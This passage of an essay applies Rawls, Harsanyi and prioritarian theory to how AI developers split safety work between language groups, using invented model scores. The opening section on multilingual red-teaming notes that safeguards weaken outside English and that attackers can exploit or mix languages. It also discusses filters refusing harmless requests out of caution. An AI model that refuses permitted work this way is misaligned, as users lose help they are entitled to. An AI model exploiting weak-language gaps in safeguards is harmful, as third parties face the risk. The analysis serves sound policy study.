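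Layers of this kind resemble Varian's city with several walls. If *g* is the strength of safeguard *k* in language *L*, and an attacker has to get past every safeguard, a rough version of the combined rule is

$$G = \min_L \max_k \; g_{kL}$$

A language is then a weak point only if every safeguard is weak in it. Suppose a filter stops 95% of harmful requests in both languages of the earlier example. In the weak language, the model and filter together now stop at least 95%, up from 80% with the model alone. But if the filter stops only 70% there, it may add nothing, because it may catch only requests that the model would have refused anyway. If the two failed independently, they would together stop 94%. So the value of a second layer depends on whether its developers trained it on the same languages as the first.

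A more basic objection, from Brooks, is that the islanders don't have to depend on the lowest dike. If two owners split a square island, each has two sides' worth of coast. The more cautious owner can build a third side across the middle and stay dry whatever the neighbor does. This costs more than a shared dike, because the owners build five sides in total instead of four. A hospital can protect itself from cyberattacks in a similar way by repairing the flaws in its own software. It is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a contagious disease, so the weakest-link model fits help with biological weapons better than it fits most cybercrime.

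### Why attack testing needs more languages

The Frontier Model Forum, a safety body founded by leading AI developers, explains the industry's reasoning on this in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The brief argues that malicious users do not work only in English and that a model's behavior in English may not predict its behavior in other languages.

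The Forum would prioritize languages for tests of ordinary use partly by number of speakers. It wants broader coverage for tests that imitate attackers, because "adversarial attacks can exploit any language even where ordinary usage is limited". An attacker can also mix languages, dialects and scripts, so even a complete list of languages would not cover every case.

The Forum wants developers to measure uplift more than refusals. Uplift is how much further a user gets with the model than without it, and the comparison should include what the user could find by searching the web in the same language. If the 20% of requests that get through in a weak language yield only what any search would find, the gap matters less than it appears from refusal rates alone. The gap could also matter more, because some technical knowledge exists mainly in languages other than English, and a test in English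 may miss what a model can draw from it. Local conditions matter too. An answer that poses little risk in one country may be real help to an attacker in a country that doesn't control access to biological materials.

The brief offers more reasoning than evidence. Its claim that safeguards weaken outside English is based largely on studies by Shen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, neither of which measured uplift. The Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear whether the failures lie in the models, in the filters around them or in both. It recommends testing the two separately, which would show whether a language with weak safeguards is weak in one layer of protection or in all of them.

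### Harms that stay within a language community

Some harms fall on third parties without threatening everyone. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give Myanmar and Ethiopia as examples. An assessment commissioned by Facebook concluded that before 2018 the company had done too little to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International reported that Meta's systems failed to deal properly with posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia.

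Both cases concern software that screens people's posts, but a chatbot that writes scams or incitement could do harm in the same way. The victims are the people who can read the message, so better screening in English would not have protected them. The worse screening in their language also put few English speakers at risk. How much to spend on protecting them is again a question of justice, here between language communities.

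Making the software stricter may not help the community either. Sabadin and colleagues describe a message asking a child not to tell their mother about "our chats". It may be grooming if it comes from an unknown adult, but it is harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise. Software that cannot tell the two apart has to block both or allow both. When developers raise its sensitivity without good data in the community's language, it catches more abuse but also blocks more of the community's ordinary speech.

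Sabadin and colleagues tested five moderation systems in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at distinguishing harmful messages from harmless ones that looked similar. One system had its highest rates of both missing harmful messages and flagging harmless ones in the same language. This gives limited support to their view that the same communities tend to suffer both errors. They acknowledge that most of the earlier evidence for each error comes from different groups.

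### Which harms set groups against each other

For self-harm, medical advice and abuse within a language community, improving safety in one language mostly benefits that language's speakers. The groups' interests therefore conflict whenever the money or training effort could have gone to another language. Improving the stronger language can do more good in total, as in the self-harm example, so the choice depends on how much priority the worst-served group deserves.

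For weapons and large-scale attacks, speakers of the strong language have good reason to want the weak one fixed first. The two groups' interests conflict over who puts up with the extra refusals. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cyber filters will block some harmless requests "out of an abundance of caution". If a developer adds similar caution only in the weak language, only its speakers face the extra refusals, such as a chemistry student whose homework question the model now refuses. They make up 10% of the users in the example, so they get about 10% of the benefit if everyone is equally at risk. A target that protects everyone from the most serious harms could therefore leave the worst-served users with an even less useful model.

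## Maximizing the average or the position of the worst-off

When two groups of users compete for the same safety work, a developer has to decide how much priority the worse-served group deserves. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls disagreed about the same question for whole societies. They started from nearly the same thought experiment, but Harsanyi concluded that a society should maximize average well-being, while Rawls concluded that it should make its worst-off members as well off as possible.

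### Choosing without knowing who you will be

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology but not their own class, talents, aims in life or attitude to risk, so nobody can choose principles that favor themselves. Rawls argues that because this situation is fair, whatever principles people would agree to in it are fair too, even though no one has actually made such an agreement.

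Harsanyi had used the idea earlier. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, trace his version to a paper of 1953, and Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, points to a still earlier one by the economist William Vickrey in 1945. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, asks the chooser to assume the same chance of being any of the *n* people in a society. If *u* is a person's utility, a measure of how far that person gets what matters to them, the chooser can expect

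$$E[u] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\,u_i$$

This is the society's average utility. A rational chooser prefers more expected utility to less, and so picks the society with the highest average.

Harsanyi gives two reasons for the equal chances. One is that someone with no evidence for one possibility over another should treat them as equally likely. The other is moral, since giving everyone the same chance is a way of giving everyone's interests the same weight.

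He averages utilities, which he would estimate from the risks people are willing to take. Someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must want the $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as the $5. A model's score for a group is a much cruder measure of utility, because a one-point gain may matter more to one user than to another.

### Why Rawls withheld the probabilities

Rawls accepts that people behind the veil would choose to maximize the average if they reasoned with equal probabilities, but he objects that nothing they know supports those probabilities. They are settling the terms on which they and their descendants will live, and he thinks it irresponsible to stake so much on probabilities that come from ignorance alone. He has them reason instead by maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is best.

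Rawls calls maximin an unusual rule and recommends it only under three conditions. The chooser must have little or no basis for estimating probabilities, and must care very little about getting more than the minimum that maximin guarantees. The other options must also be ones that could lead to outcomes the chooser could hardly accept, such as slavery in a society that allows it for the general good. Rawls believes the choice behind the veil of ignorance meets these conditions to a very high degree.

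Rawls illustrates the rule with three decisions whose results depend on circumstances the chooser can't predict. The figures are gains and losses in hundreds of dollars. The last column, which is not in his example, gives the average if all three circumstances are equally likely.

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 | 4.3 |
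| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 | 4.3 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | **5** | **6.3** |

Decision 3 is the best choice under both maximin and averaging, so the example gives no reason to prefer one rule to the other. Harsanyi suspects this is typical. In his view, maximin leads to sensible choices only where maximizing expected utility would lead to much the same ones.

This reasoning leads Rawls to the difference principle, which permits inequalities in wealth and authority only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. For example, high earnings for entrepreneurs are just if they lead to investment that raises the long-term prospects of unskilled workers, and if lowering those earnings would leave the workers worse off. The principle applies only within a system of equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, which a society may not trade away for economic gains.

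Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, later wrote that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things". He gave reasons for the standard of fairness that do not depend on the rule for uncertain choices, so an objection to the rule is not automatically an objection to the standard.

### Harsanyi's objections

Harsanyi makes both kinds of objection. Suppose a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The worst result of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash. Under maximin, the New Yorker should therefore take the dull job, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, nobody should ever cross a street, because a car might hit them.

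Rawls can reply that this case meets none of his conditions, since the traveler knows that crashes are rare and cares a great deal about having a good job. Harsanyi's further argument is harder to answer. He imagines offering someone a free choice between two bets, one that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Anyone who picks the first bet acts as if the candidate has at least an even chance, whether or not they have thought about probabilities. Similarly, a person who follows maximin behind the veil acts as if they were almost certain to end up worst off, which Harsanyi sees no reason to think likely.

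Rawls and Harsanyi also disagree about which principle the choosers could more easily defend to their descendants. Rawls thinks it is maximin, because it exposes them to less risk. Harsanyi answers that every descendant except the worst-off could complain of having lost something important, perhaps a life-saving drug, for a small benefit to someone else.

Harsanyi develops this complaint through moral counterexamples. In the first, two patients have pneumonia and a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although it would do far more good for the otherwise healthy patient.

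This example is weaker than it looks, because Harsanyi judges who is worse off by the patients' condition before treatment. Whichever patient goes without the drug dies now, so the worst outcome is about equally bad either way. Rawls describes a version of his principle for such ties, now called leximin. It compares the worst-off first, then the second worst-off if the first comparison is a tie, and so on. The second comparison here is between a normal life and a few extra months, so leximin gives the drug to the otherwise healthy patient, as Harsanyi would.

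Harsanyi's other examples are harder for Rawls, because the same person is worst off whatever happens. In one, a society has some spare resources that it cannot divide. It can teach higher mathematics to an exceptionally gifted person who longs to learn it, or give a person with a severe intellectual disability training that might help them learn to tie their shoelaces. Both maximin and leximin favor the training, and would still favor it if many people had to give up higher education as a result.

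Rawls thinks that denying the worse-off a benefit because others would gain more from it treats them, in Kant's phrase, merely as a means. Harsanyi finds this a forced reading of Kant. He argues that declining to give someone a resource they had no prior claim to does not use that person for anything, and that if it did, maximin would use the better-off in the same way.

### What the two rules choose

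The four versions of the invented model pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Group A had 90% of the users. The first version scored 95 for group A and 60 for group B, the second 93 and 76, the third 84 and 78, and the fourth 60 and 60.

A developer following maximin would choose option 3. In 1,000 exchanges, option 3 produces 81 more failures in group A than option 2 and two fewer in group B. B's two-point gain may not be real. If the developer tested each version on 300 requests in B's language, two equally good versions could easily differ by two points through chance. Strict maximin would still require the developer to accept A's nine-point loss.

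Rawls's conditions give little support for this choice. The developer knows roughly how many people are in each group, so a user behind the veil would know they had about a one in ten chance of being in B. Few people would be indifferent between scores of 84 and 93. A score of 60 might be unacceptable for medical advice, but it is hard to see how 76 could be intolerable if 78 is satisfactory. The conditions could justify rejecting option 1, but not preferring option 3 to option 2.

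Rawls considers an extreme version of the same objection, that it seems strange for the justice of a billion-dollar gain for the better-off to depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replies that such choices don't come up in a society with equal liberties and open careers, where rising prospects at the top also raise those at the bottom, at least up to a point. Arrow thinks this is plainly false, since a government can cut welfare payments and taxes on high incomes at the same time. He adds that if everyone's prospects did rise together, maximin and the average would recommend the same policies. Rawls's reply doesn't help a developer choose between options 2 and 3, because the option that is better for one group is worse for the other.

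Option 1 has the highest average score, but it may not be the best option under Harsanyi's rule, which averages utilities. Option 2 lowers A's score by two points and raises B's by sixteen. Since A has nine times as many users, option 2 has a higher average utility than option 1 if a point is worth more than an eighth more to a user in B than to one in A. That could easily be true if people in B have no other good source of advice in their language. Option 3 has a higher average utility than option 2 only if a point is worth more than 40 times as much to a user in B. A follower of Harsanyi could therefore readily choose option 2, but almost never option 3. Someone could also choose option 2 by giving extra moral weight to the worse-off, even if a point benefits them no more than it benefits others.

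Leximin ranks option 3 the same way maximin does, but the two rules differ on options 1 and 4, which both have a minimum of 60. Maximin ranks these two equally, while leximin ranks option 1 higher because the other group does better under it. Leximin always ranks a Pareto improvement above the option it improves on.

### Is an AI model a basic institution?

Rawls intended the difference principle for the "basic structure" of society, not for products. That structure includes the constitution, the economic system and the family, which shape people's prospects from birth. Nobody chooses which institutions to be born under. Rawls warned that principles suited to them may not work for private associations. When Harsanyi raised the case of the two patients, Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle".

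Harsanyi found this answer inept. A health service with hundreds of thousands of patients has to decide whether to favor those who would benefit most or those who are most hopelessly ill, so the example works on any scale. He asked how many people it would take for one moral principle to replace another. But Rawls does not need such a number if the kind of institution matters rather than the number of people. Arrow notes that Rawls's principles apply to the choice of institutions, not to each allocation those institutions make.

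Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some AI systems now belong to the basic structure of society. Courts use algorithms in bail and parole decisions, welfare offices use them to decide who qualifies for support, and banks use them to decide who gets a loan. These systems profoundly affect people's lives, including whether inequalities build up over time until some people have no real choice about the terms they live on. Gabriel concludes that such systems should make the worst-off as well off as any alternative design could, and that improving on the status quo is not enough.

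The opposite answer also has support. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (2024) describes a disagreement among Rawls's readers. Some count only institutions with the legal power to coerce people, which would leave out private companies. Gabriel is also less sure about AI outside the main public and economic institutions, such as search engines and recommendation systems. These probably have profound effects, but it is less clear that a society needs to regulate them to stop inequality from building up.

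A general chatbot falls between these cases. Unlike someone dealing with a court or a tax system, a user who gets poor answers can switch to another company's model. Switching does little for speakers of a language that every model handles badly. If a welfare office made the chatbot the only way to apply for support, there would be a strong case for treating it as part of the basic structure. Even then, the difference principle would apply to the whole service, and the office might help the worst-off more by hiring interpreters than by choosing option 3.

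The worst-served users of a model are also not necessarily the least advantaged members of society. Rawls identifies the least advantaged by their lifetime prospects, including income and wealth. AI models work poorly in both Breton and Igbo, but Breton speakers live mostly in France, usually also speak French, and are much richer on average than Igbo speakers. Because Rawls's principle concerns long-term prospects, it could even permit choosing option 2 over option 3 if the extra income from serving group A well paid for a much better model for group B later.

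Rawls allows that an argument by the economist Francis Edgeworth might justify maximizing total utility in minor questions of policy. Edgeworth argued that doing so in every decision will probably be best for each person in the long run, since people who lose from one decision will gain from others. Rawls objects that this works only if each decision has small effects and the losses fall more or less at random.

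New versions of an AI model are released often, and a single release may not matter much to most users. But the shortage of training text that lowers scores for speakers of some languages in one release will probably lower them in the next, so the same people will tend to lose out each time. Edgeworth's argument is more convincing where the worst-served group changes from model to model.

### Many small losses against one large loss

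Some philosophers object to averaging without relying on the veil. They think it is wrong to add up many people's small losses and weigh the total against one person's large loss, because none of the many has nearly as much to lose. T. M. Scanlon gives the example of a technician trapped in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a football match that a huge audience is watching. Scanlon thinks they should free him however many viewers there are.

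In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) explains why the veil of ignorance hides this objection. He agrees with Harsanyi that people with an equal chance of being anyone would not choose the difference principle. They would maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum. But he thinks this method treats a conflict between people as if it were one person's gamble.

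He uses an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A family can move to the city, where a healthy child's life would have a value of 20 and a disabled child's a value of 10, or to a suburb, where the values would be 25 and 6. The suburb has the higher total, 31 against 30. If there were only one child, with an even chance of being healthy or disabled, the suburb would have the higher expected value for that child. With two children, the healthy one's gain does nothing for the disabled one, who is worse off in either place and has a stronger claim to the move to the city.

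Another of Otsuka's examples distinguishes this idea from both maximin and maximizing the average. A hundred people stand on the hundred steps of an escalator, one on each step, and a higher step means a better life. In the first outcome, person 1 stands on the lowest step, person 2 on the next, and so on. In the second, person 1 takes the top step and everyone else moves down one. Both outcomes have one person on each step, so the average, maximin and leximin all rank them equally. But person 1 is 99 steps lower in the first outcome than in the second, while nobody is more than one step lower in the second than in the first. Otsuka thinks anyone who wants to minimize the largest individual complaint should choose the second.

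If only the largest individual loss counted, preventing one person's broken leg could take priority over preventing a million broken arms. To avoid this result, Alex Voorhoeve and others defend limited aggregation, which lets smaller losses together outweigh a larger one only if each is large enough relative to it. On this view, no number of mild headaches could outweigh a death, but enough cases of paralysis might.

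How this applies to options 1 and 2 depends on what counts as a person's loss. Suppose everyone often uses the model for everyday tasks. Over 100 exchanges, each person in group A would experience about two more failures under option 2 than under option 1, and each person in group B about 16 fewer. Each person in group B therefore has more at stake than anyone in group A. Someone who thinks two extra failures are too few to count against avoiding 16 would choose option 2, however large group A is.

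Suppose instead that each person asks one question, in a crisis, and that a failure is equally disastrous for anyone. Option 2 spares 16 people in group B for every 18 more it harms in group A. Every loss is large, so limited aggregation allows the developer to add them up, and option 1 harms slightly fewer people. A defender of option 2 could still argue that it lowers each person's risk beforehand by 16 points in B and raises it by only two in A. Philosophers disagree about whether to compare people's risks or what eventually happens to them.

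Critics of averaging disagree about whether option 2 or option 3 is better. Otsuka defends the difference principle by asking how anyone could justify giving more to people who are already better off at the expense of those who are worse off. That reasoning favors option 3, because A is still ahead of B there, by 84 to 78. But even ignoring group size, preferring option 3 to option 2 requires counting a point for B at least four and a half times as much as a point for A.

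### What people choose behind the veil

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee et al., 2023) reports five online studies of how people choose a principle for an AI assistant. The researchers recruited 2,508 UK residents and analyzed the answers of 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a small bonus. The other three members were computer programs, though in most of the studies participants believed they were people. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four fields, which ranged from very poor to very rich.

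Participants chose between two principles for the assistant. It could maximize the number of trees collected by helping those with the richest fields, or it could help the most disadvantaged. Weidinger and colleagues call the second principle "prioritarian", but they describe it as maximizing the minimum, which is maximin. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, as if behind a veil of ignorance, and the rest chose afterwards.

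The table shows how much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the worst-off. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. A ratio of 2.6 would, for example, raise the share of people making that choice from 50% to 72%.

| Study | Version | People recruited | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written description of the harvest | 239 | 9.3 | 2.7–37.6 |
| 2 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 890 | 2.6 | 1.5–4.5 |
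| 3 | Playable game | 891 | 2.2 | 1.2–4.0 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were programs | 253 | 4.5 | 1.4–16.8 |
| 5 | Principles labeled only "A" and "B" | 235 | no clear effect | |

The two large studies give the most reliable estimates, and their effects are much smaller than the first study's. Study 5 showed participants the same charts of who would get what but did not describe each principle in words. The veil's effect therefore seems to depend partly on how researchers describe the choice.

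The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In study 2, some of those who had chosen to help the worst-off now stood to gain from switching. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and now stood to lose by it, only about 30% kept their choice, with or without the veil. This second round was hypothetical, so keeping the same principle did not cost anyone money.

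Weidinger and colleagues conclude that concern for fairness drove the choices more than fear of risk. In study 1, mentions of fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for 6.5%. But the comparison favors fairness, because the fairness measure comes from participants' explanations of the choice they had just made, and people who have decided to help the worst-off will naturally call that choice fair. The risk measure comes from a general questionnaire.

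The experiment resembles Harsanyi's veil more than Rawls's, because participants could see all four positions and had a one in four chance of each. Most of those behind the veil still chose to help the worst-off, which is some evidence that people in this situation don't simply maximize the average, at least when it is measured in trees. This doesn't refute Harsanyi, whose argument is about what rational people should choose and allows a tree to matter more to someone who has few.

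It also gives little guidance on options 2 and 3. The participants were dividing up extra help, so nobody's harvest fell below what it would have been without the assistant. They could not choose an average with a guaranteed minimum, although Weidinger and colleagues note that such mixed principles did well in earlier experiments. The researchers accept that results like theirs can inform a debate about justice but not settle it. All the participants were fluent in English, and the researchers suggest testing whether people in other countries would choose differently.

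## Giving extra weight to the worse-off

A developer can use prioritarianism instead of the plain average or maximin. Prioritarians count everyone's gains, but they give more weight to a gain of a given size when it goes to someone worse off. They can prefer option 2, which scores 93 for group A and 76 for group B, to both option 1 (95 and 60) and option 3 (84 and 78). The choice depends on how much extra weight the worse-off get and on what makes a user worse off.

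### Parfit's priority view

In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) started from Nagel's example of a family choosing between the city and the suburb. In Parfit's version, moving from the city to the suburb would raise the healthy child's welfare from 20 to 25 and lower the disabled child's from 10 to 9, so the suburb has the higher total. Nagel still thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, though he allowed that other considerations could outweigh this.

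An egalitarian would explain the urgency by saying it is bad for one child to be worse off than the other. Parfit argued instead that the disabled child's low position makes each benefit to that child matter more, whether or not anyone else is better off. He compared this to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. Prioritarians therefore avoid the leveling-down objection to egalitarianism, because they see nothing good in harming the healthy child merely to close the gap.

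Each of Parfit's units is an equal benefit to whoever gets it, unlike a sum of money. A hundred dollars usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, and a utilitarian, who wants the largest total of well-being, would give it to the poor person for that reason alone. A prioritarian would go further and favor the poor person even if the rich one would benefit slightly more.

Both reasons can apply to a model's users. A point may do more good in group B because its members have no other source of advice, and the good it does may also matter more because they are worse off. The two effects multiply, so if a point does 10% more good in B and each unit of good counts 5% more there, a point for B counts 15.5% more than a point for A.

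### Adding up weighted well-being

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), by Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug, gives the standard formula. If *w* is a person's lifetime well-being, the value of an outcome for *N* people is

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g(w_i)$$

The function *g* is increasing, so a gain to anyone improves the outcome. It is also concave, meaning its curve flattens as well-being rises, so the same gain adds less when it goes to someone who is already well off. If *g* were a straight line, the formula would be utilitarian.

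The square root is a simple example of such a curve. If one person is at 10 and another is at 2, moving three units from the first to the second leaves them at 7 and 5. The total stays at 12, so utilitarians would be indifferent to the transfer. But the sum of the square roots rises from 4.58 to 4.88, so by this measure the transfer is an improvement.

Suppose for now that a group's score measures how well off each of its members is. For each of the four versions of the model, the table shows the average of the square roots of all users' scores. The last column shows the square of that average, which is the score that would be just as good overall if every user had it.

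| | Calculation | Value | Equally good uniform score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.9√95 + 0.1√60 | 9.547 | 91.14 |
| Option 2 | 0.9√93 + 0.1√76 | **9.551** | **91.22** |
| Option 3 | 0.9√84 + 0.1√78 | 9.132 | 83.39 |
| Option 4 | 0.9√60 + 0.1√60 | 7.746 | 60 |

Option 2 scores highest, but by less than a tenth of a point. Option 3 is almost eight points behind. The square root gives B some priority, but far too little to make up for A's nine-point loss.

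### The break-even weight

A developer can work out how much priority a sacrifice requires without choosing a curve. Let *s* be each group's share of users, *L* what group A loses per person and *G* what group B gains. The change is worthwhile if a point for someone in B counts for more than *k* times a point for someone in A, where

$$k = \frac{s_A \, L_A}{s_B \, G_B}$$

In moving from option 1 to option 2, A loses two points and B gains 16, so *k* = (0.9 × 2) / (0.1 × 16) = 1.125. In moving from option 2 to option 3, A loses nine points and B gains two, so *k* = (0.9 × 9) / (0.1 × 2) = 40.5. Harsanyi's rule gave the same thresholds for how much more useful a point must be to someone in B than to someone in A. A prioritarian can reach them by combining the greater usefulness of a point to someone in B with the extra weight given to the worse-off.

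If chance in testing accounted for half of B's two-point gain, the second figure would double to 81.

In Nagel's example, if the family moves to the city, the healthy child loses five units of well-being and the disabled child gains one. The two choices are equally good if each unit for the disabled child counts five times as much as a unit for the healthy child. Adding the square roots of the children's well-being gives the disabled child less weight than that, so the suburb scores higher, 8.00 to 7.63. Prioritarian views differ in how much extra weight they give the worse-off, so a person can hold one without agreeing that the family should move to the city.

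One common set of curves, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, gives a unit of well-being for someone at level $w$ a weight proportional to $w^{-\gamma}$. When γ (gamma) is zero, everyone's gains count equally. The square root has a γ of one half, and as γ grows the results approach maximin. A γ of 2 is just enough to choose the city. For the model, option 2 is best at every γ from about 0.36 to about 29. At 29, a point for someone at 60 would count about 600,000 times as much as one for someone at 95. Hardly anyone who thinks of priority as a matter of degree would go that far, so prioritarians mainly disagree over whether to choose option 1 or option 2.

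### Weight by rank

Buchak, in *Relative Priority*, agrees that the worse-off should get extra weight but ties the weight to their rank in the group instead of their absolute level. She uses a function *I(p)* for the importance of the best-off share *p* of the population. For two groups with B behind, the value is

$$V = w_B + I(s_A)\,(w_A - w_B)$$

Everyone gets at least B's score, so that part counts in full. Only the best-off 90% get the rest, so it counts for less. In one of Buchak's examples, the importance of each group is the square of its share. The best-off 90% then have an importance of 0.81, and option 1 scores 60 + 0.81 × 35 = 88.35. Option 2 scores 89.77 and option 3 scores 82.86, so option 2 again comes out highest, by a wider margin than with the square root. Each person in B counts about 2.1 times as much as each person in A, however far apart the two groups' scores are.

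Buchak uses rank because she thinks we learn more about how good a society is from the lives of its worse-off members, much as we learn more about a chain's strength from its weakest link. Maximin is the extreme case, in which only the worst-off person counts.

The usual objection to rank weights is that people unaffected by a decision can change the verdict. Suppose groups A and B together make up a tenth of the developer's users, and the other nine tenths score 99 under every option. A and B now both rank near the bottom, so a person in B counts only about 1.05 times as much as a person in A. That is below the break-even weight of 1.125, so option 1 beats option 2, even though nothing has changed for anyone in A or B. Under Parfit's view, the other users make no difference to the comparison.

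Buchak accepts this consequence. She argues that overall good is always the good of a particular set of people, and that option 2 can be better for A and B while option 1 is better for all the users together. A developer who uses rank weights must therefore first decide whose good to count. That is awkward for a safety target, because merging two products' users into one report could reverse a decision about a language even if neither team had changed how its product handles that language.

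### One person facing a risk

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) argued in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* that prioritarians go wrong when only one person is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Anandi, a patient who has an equal chance of developing a severe or a slight impairment. Doctors must treat her before they know which she will develop.

| | If the impairment is severe | If it is slight | Expected well-being | Average of square roots |
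|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | **2.323** |
| Treat for the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | **6** | 2.288 |

The second treatment gives Anandi the higher expected well-being, but a prioritarian who maximizes the expected square root of well-being picks the first, even though nobody else is affected.

Now suppose there are two patients and no uncertainty. Bernard will have the severe impairment, and treatment would raise him from 2 to 4. Chimwala will have the slight one, and treatment would raise her from 7 to 10. Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree that Bernard has a special claim here, as the disabled child does in Nagel's family, while Anandi has only her own gains and losses to weigh. The square root gives the same answer in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference. Their *Equality versus Priority* argues that egalitarian views better respect "both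 the unity of the individual and the separateness of persons".

Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, replied with the case of a similar patient, Dick, who is unconscious. He argued that when doctors don't know what a patient would choose, they should be more cautious on his behalf than he might be for himself. If Dick wakes up and asks for the riskier treatment, they should respect his choice. Parfit pointed out that a treatment with a lower expected benefit may turn out better for Dick, and will do so in exactly the case where he is badly off.

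The appeal to caution is plausible, but a utilitarian could say it reflects doubt about what Dick wants. A better argument for priority compares two imaginary worlds. In one, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In the other, a billion people each suffer for one minute, which adds up to slightly more agony in total. Parfit thinks the first world is clearly worse. Egalitarians cannot explain why, since everyone within each world is equally badly off, but prioritarians can. The dispute continues. O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*, discusses a case found by Otsuka himself in which prioritarianism seems to give the intuitive answer and egalitarianism does not.

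Some prioritarians restrict their view to conflicts between people, which leaves Anandi free to maximize her own expected well-being. A developer choosing between language groups would lose nothing by accepting that restriction, because the choice is such a conflict. In *Reply to Crisp*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve add that a gamble's expected benefit to each person can justify it to them only while nobody knows who will lose. The developer does know who will lose, because even before the release of option 1, a speaker of B's language faces a 40% failure rate, and no expected benefit to speakers of A's language will compensate for it.

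### Prospects or outcomes

When outcomes are uncertain, a prioritarian must decide whether to apply the curve to each person's expected well-being or to the well-being they end up with. The two methods can lead to different rankings of options 1 and 2.

Prioritarians can disagree about the crisis example, where each user asks one question and any failure is equally disastrous. If the users are otherwise alike, everyone who suffers a failure gets the same weight, whatever language they speak. A prioritarian who looks at outcomes therefore chooses option 1, which produces slightly fewer failures, under any curve. One who looks at prospects applies the curve to each person's risk beforehand and, with the square root, chooses option 2.

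Each method has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose a coin flip will decide which of two people ends up at 80 and which at 20, and the alternative is a certain 49 for both. The flip gives each person an expected 50, so it is the better prospect for both. Yet by the square root, two people at 49 are a better outcome than one at 80 and one at 20, whichever way the coin lands. Weighing outcomes therefore favors the certain 49, even though both people have a better prospect with the flip. Weighing prospects favors the flip, even though it is certain to produce the worse outcome. Utilitarians avoid the conflict because they give no extra weight to the worse-off, so they prefer 80 and 20 to 49 each.

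Parfit counts both outcomes and prospects. If doctors can save only one of two people, and the one they save will live to 80 while the other dies at 40, he thinks they should toss a coin. The outcome is equally good whoever wins, but the toss gives each person a life expectancy of 60. This mixed view could support option 2 even in the crisis example, because the outcomes differ by only two failures in 1,000 while the prospects differ a great deal. Buchak notes Otsuka's reply that the mixed view still faces the problem of the single patient.

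### What fixes the curve

Parfit's principle doesn't specify how much extra weight to give the worse-off, and how to measure well-being is just as uncertain. Some critics doubt that well-being and its moral value are separate quantities. If a prioritarian adds up the square roots of well-being, a utilitarian can call the square root "well-being" and add up the same numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a measure of well-being must be plausible on its own, before anyone uses it to rank outcomes.

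Finding such a measure is hard. Some prioritarians take it from people's choices between gambles, as Harsanyi did. In *Antiprioritarianism*, Greaves (2015) argues that this produces a different theory, which the intuition about helping the worse-off does not support. That intuition is about how well people's lives go, which their attitudes to risk may not measure.

Buchak points out that the zero point matters too. A score of zero on the developer's test means that every exchange fails, but a person whose chatbot always fails can still have a good life. Suppose the rest of life adds 100 units for each user in both groups. The square root then puts option 1 ahead, by 13.833 to 13.830. B is still as many points behind A as before, but the gap is much smaller relative to their whole lives, so the square root gives B less priority. Rank weights avoid this problem, because adding 100 to everyone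 raises every option's score by 100 and leaves the order unchanged.

### Tiny losses to very many people

However large a finite weight the worse-off get, tiny losses to enough other people can outweigh a large gain to one person. If the square root is applied to the scores alone, raising one person from 60 to 76 is worth less than sparing about 1,900 people at 95 a loss of one hundredth of a point each. Nobody would notice a loss that small, while 16 fewer failures in every 100 exchanges could matter a great deal. A steeper curve raises the number of people needed but doesn't remove the problem, and popular models have enough users to reach very high numbers.

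A further rule, that trivial losses to the best-off can never outweigh a real gain to the worst-off, conflicts with other principles that most people accept. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne prove this in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*. Their example has 500 people, 100 of them at 0 and 400 at 200.

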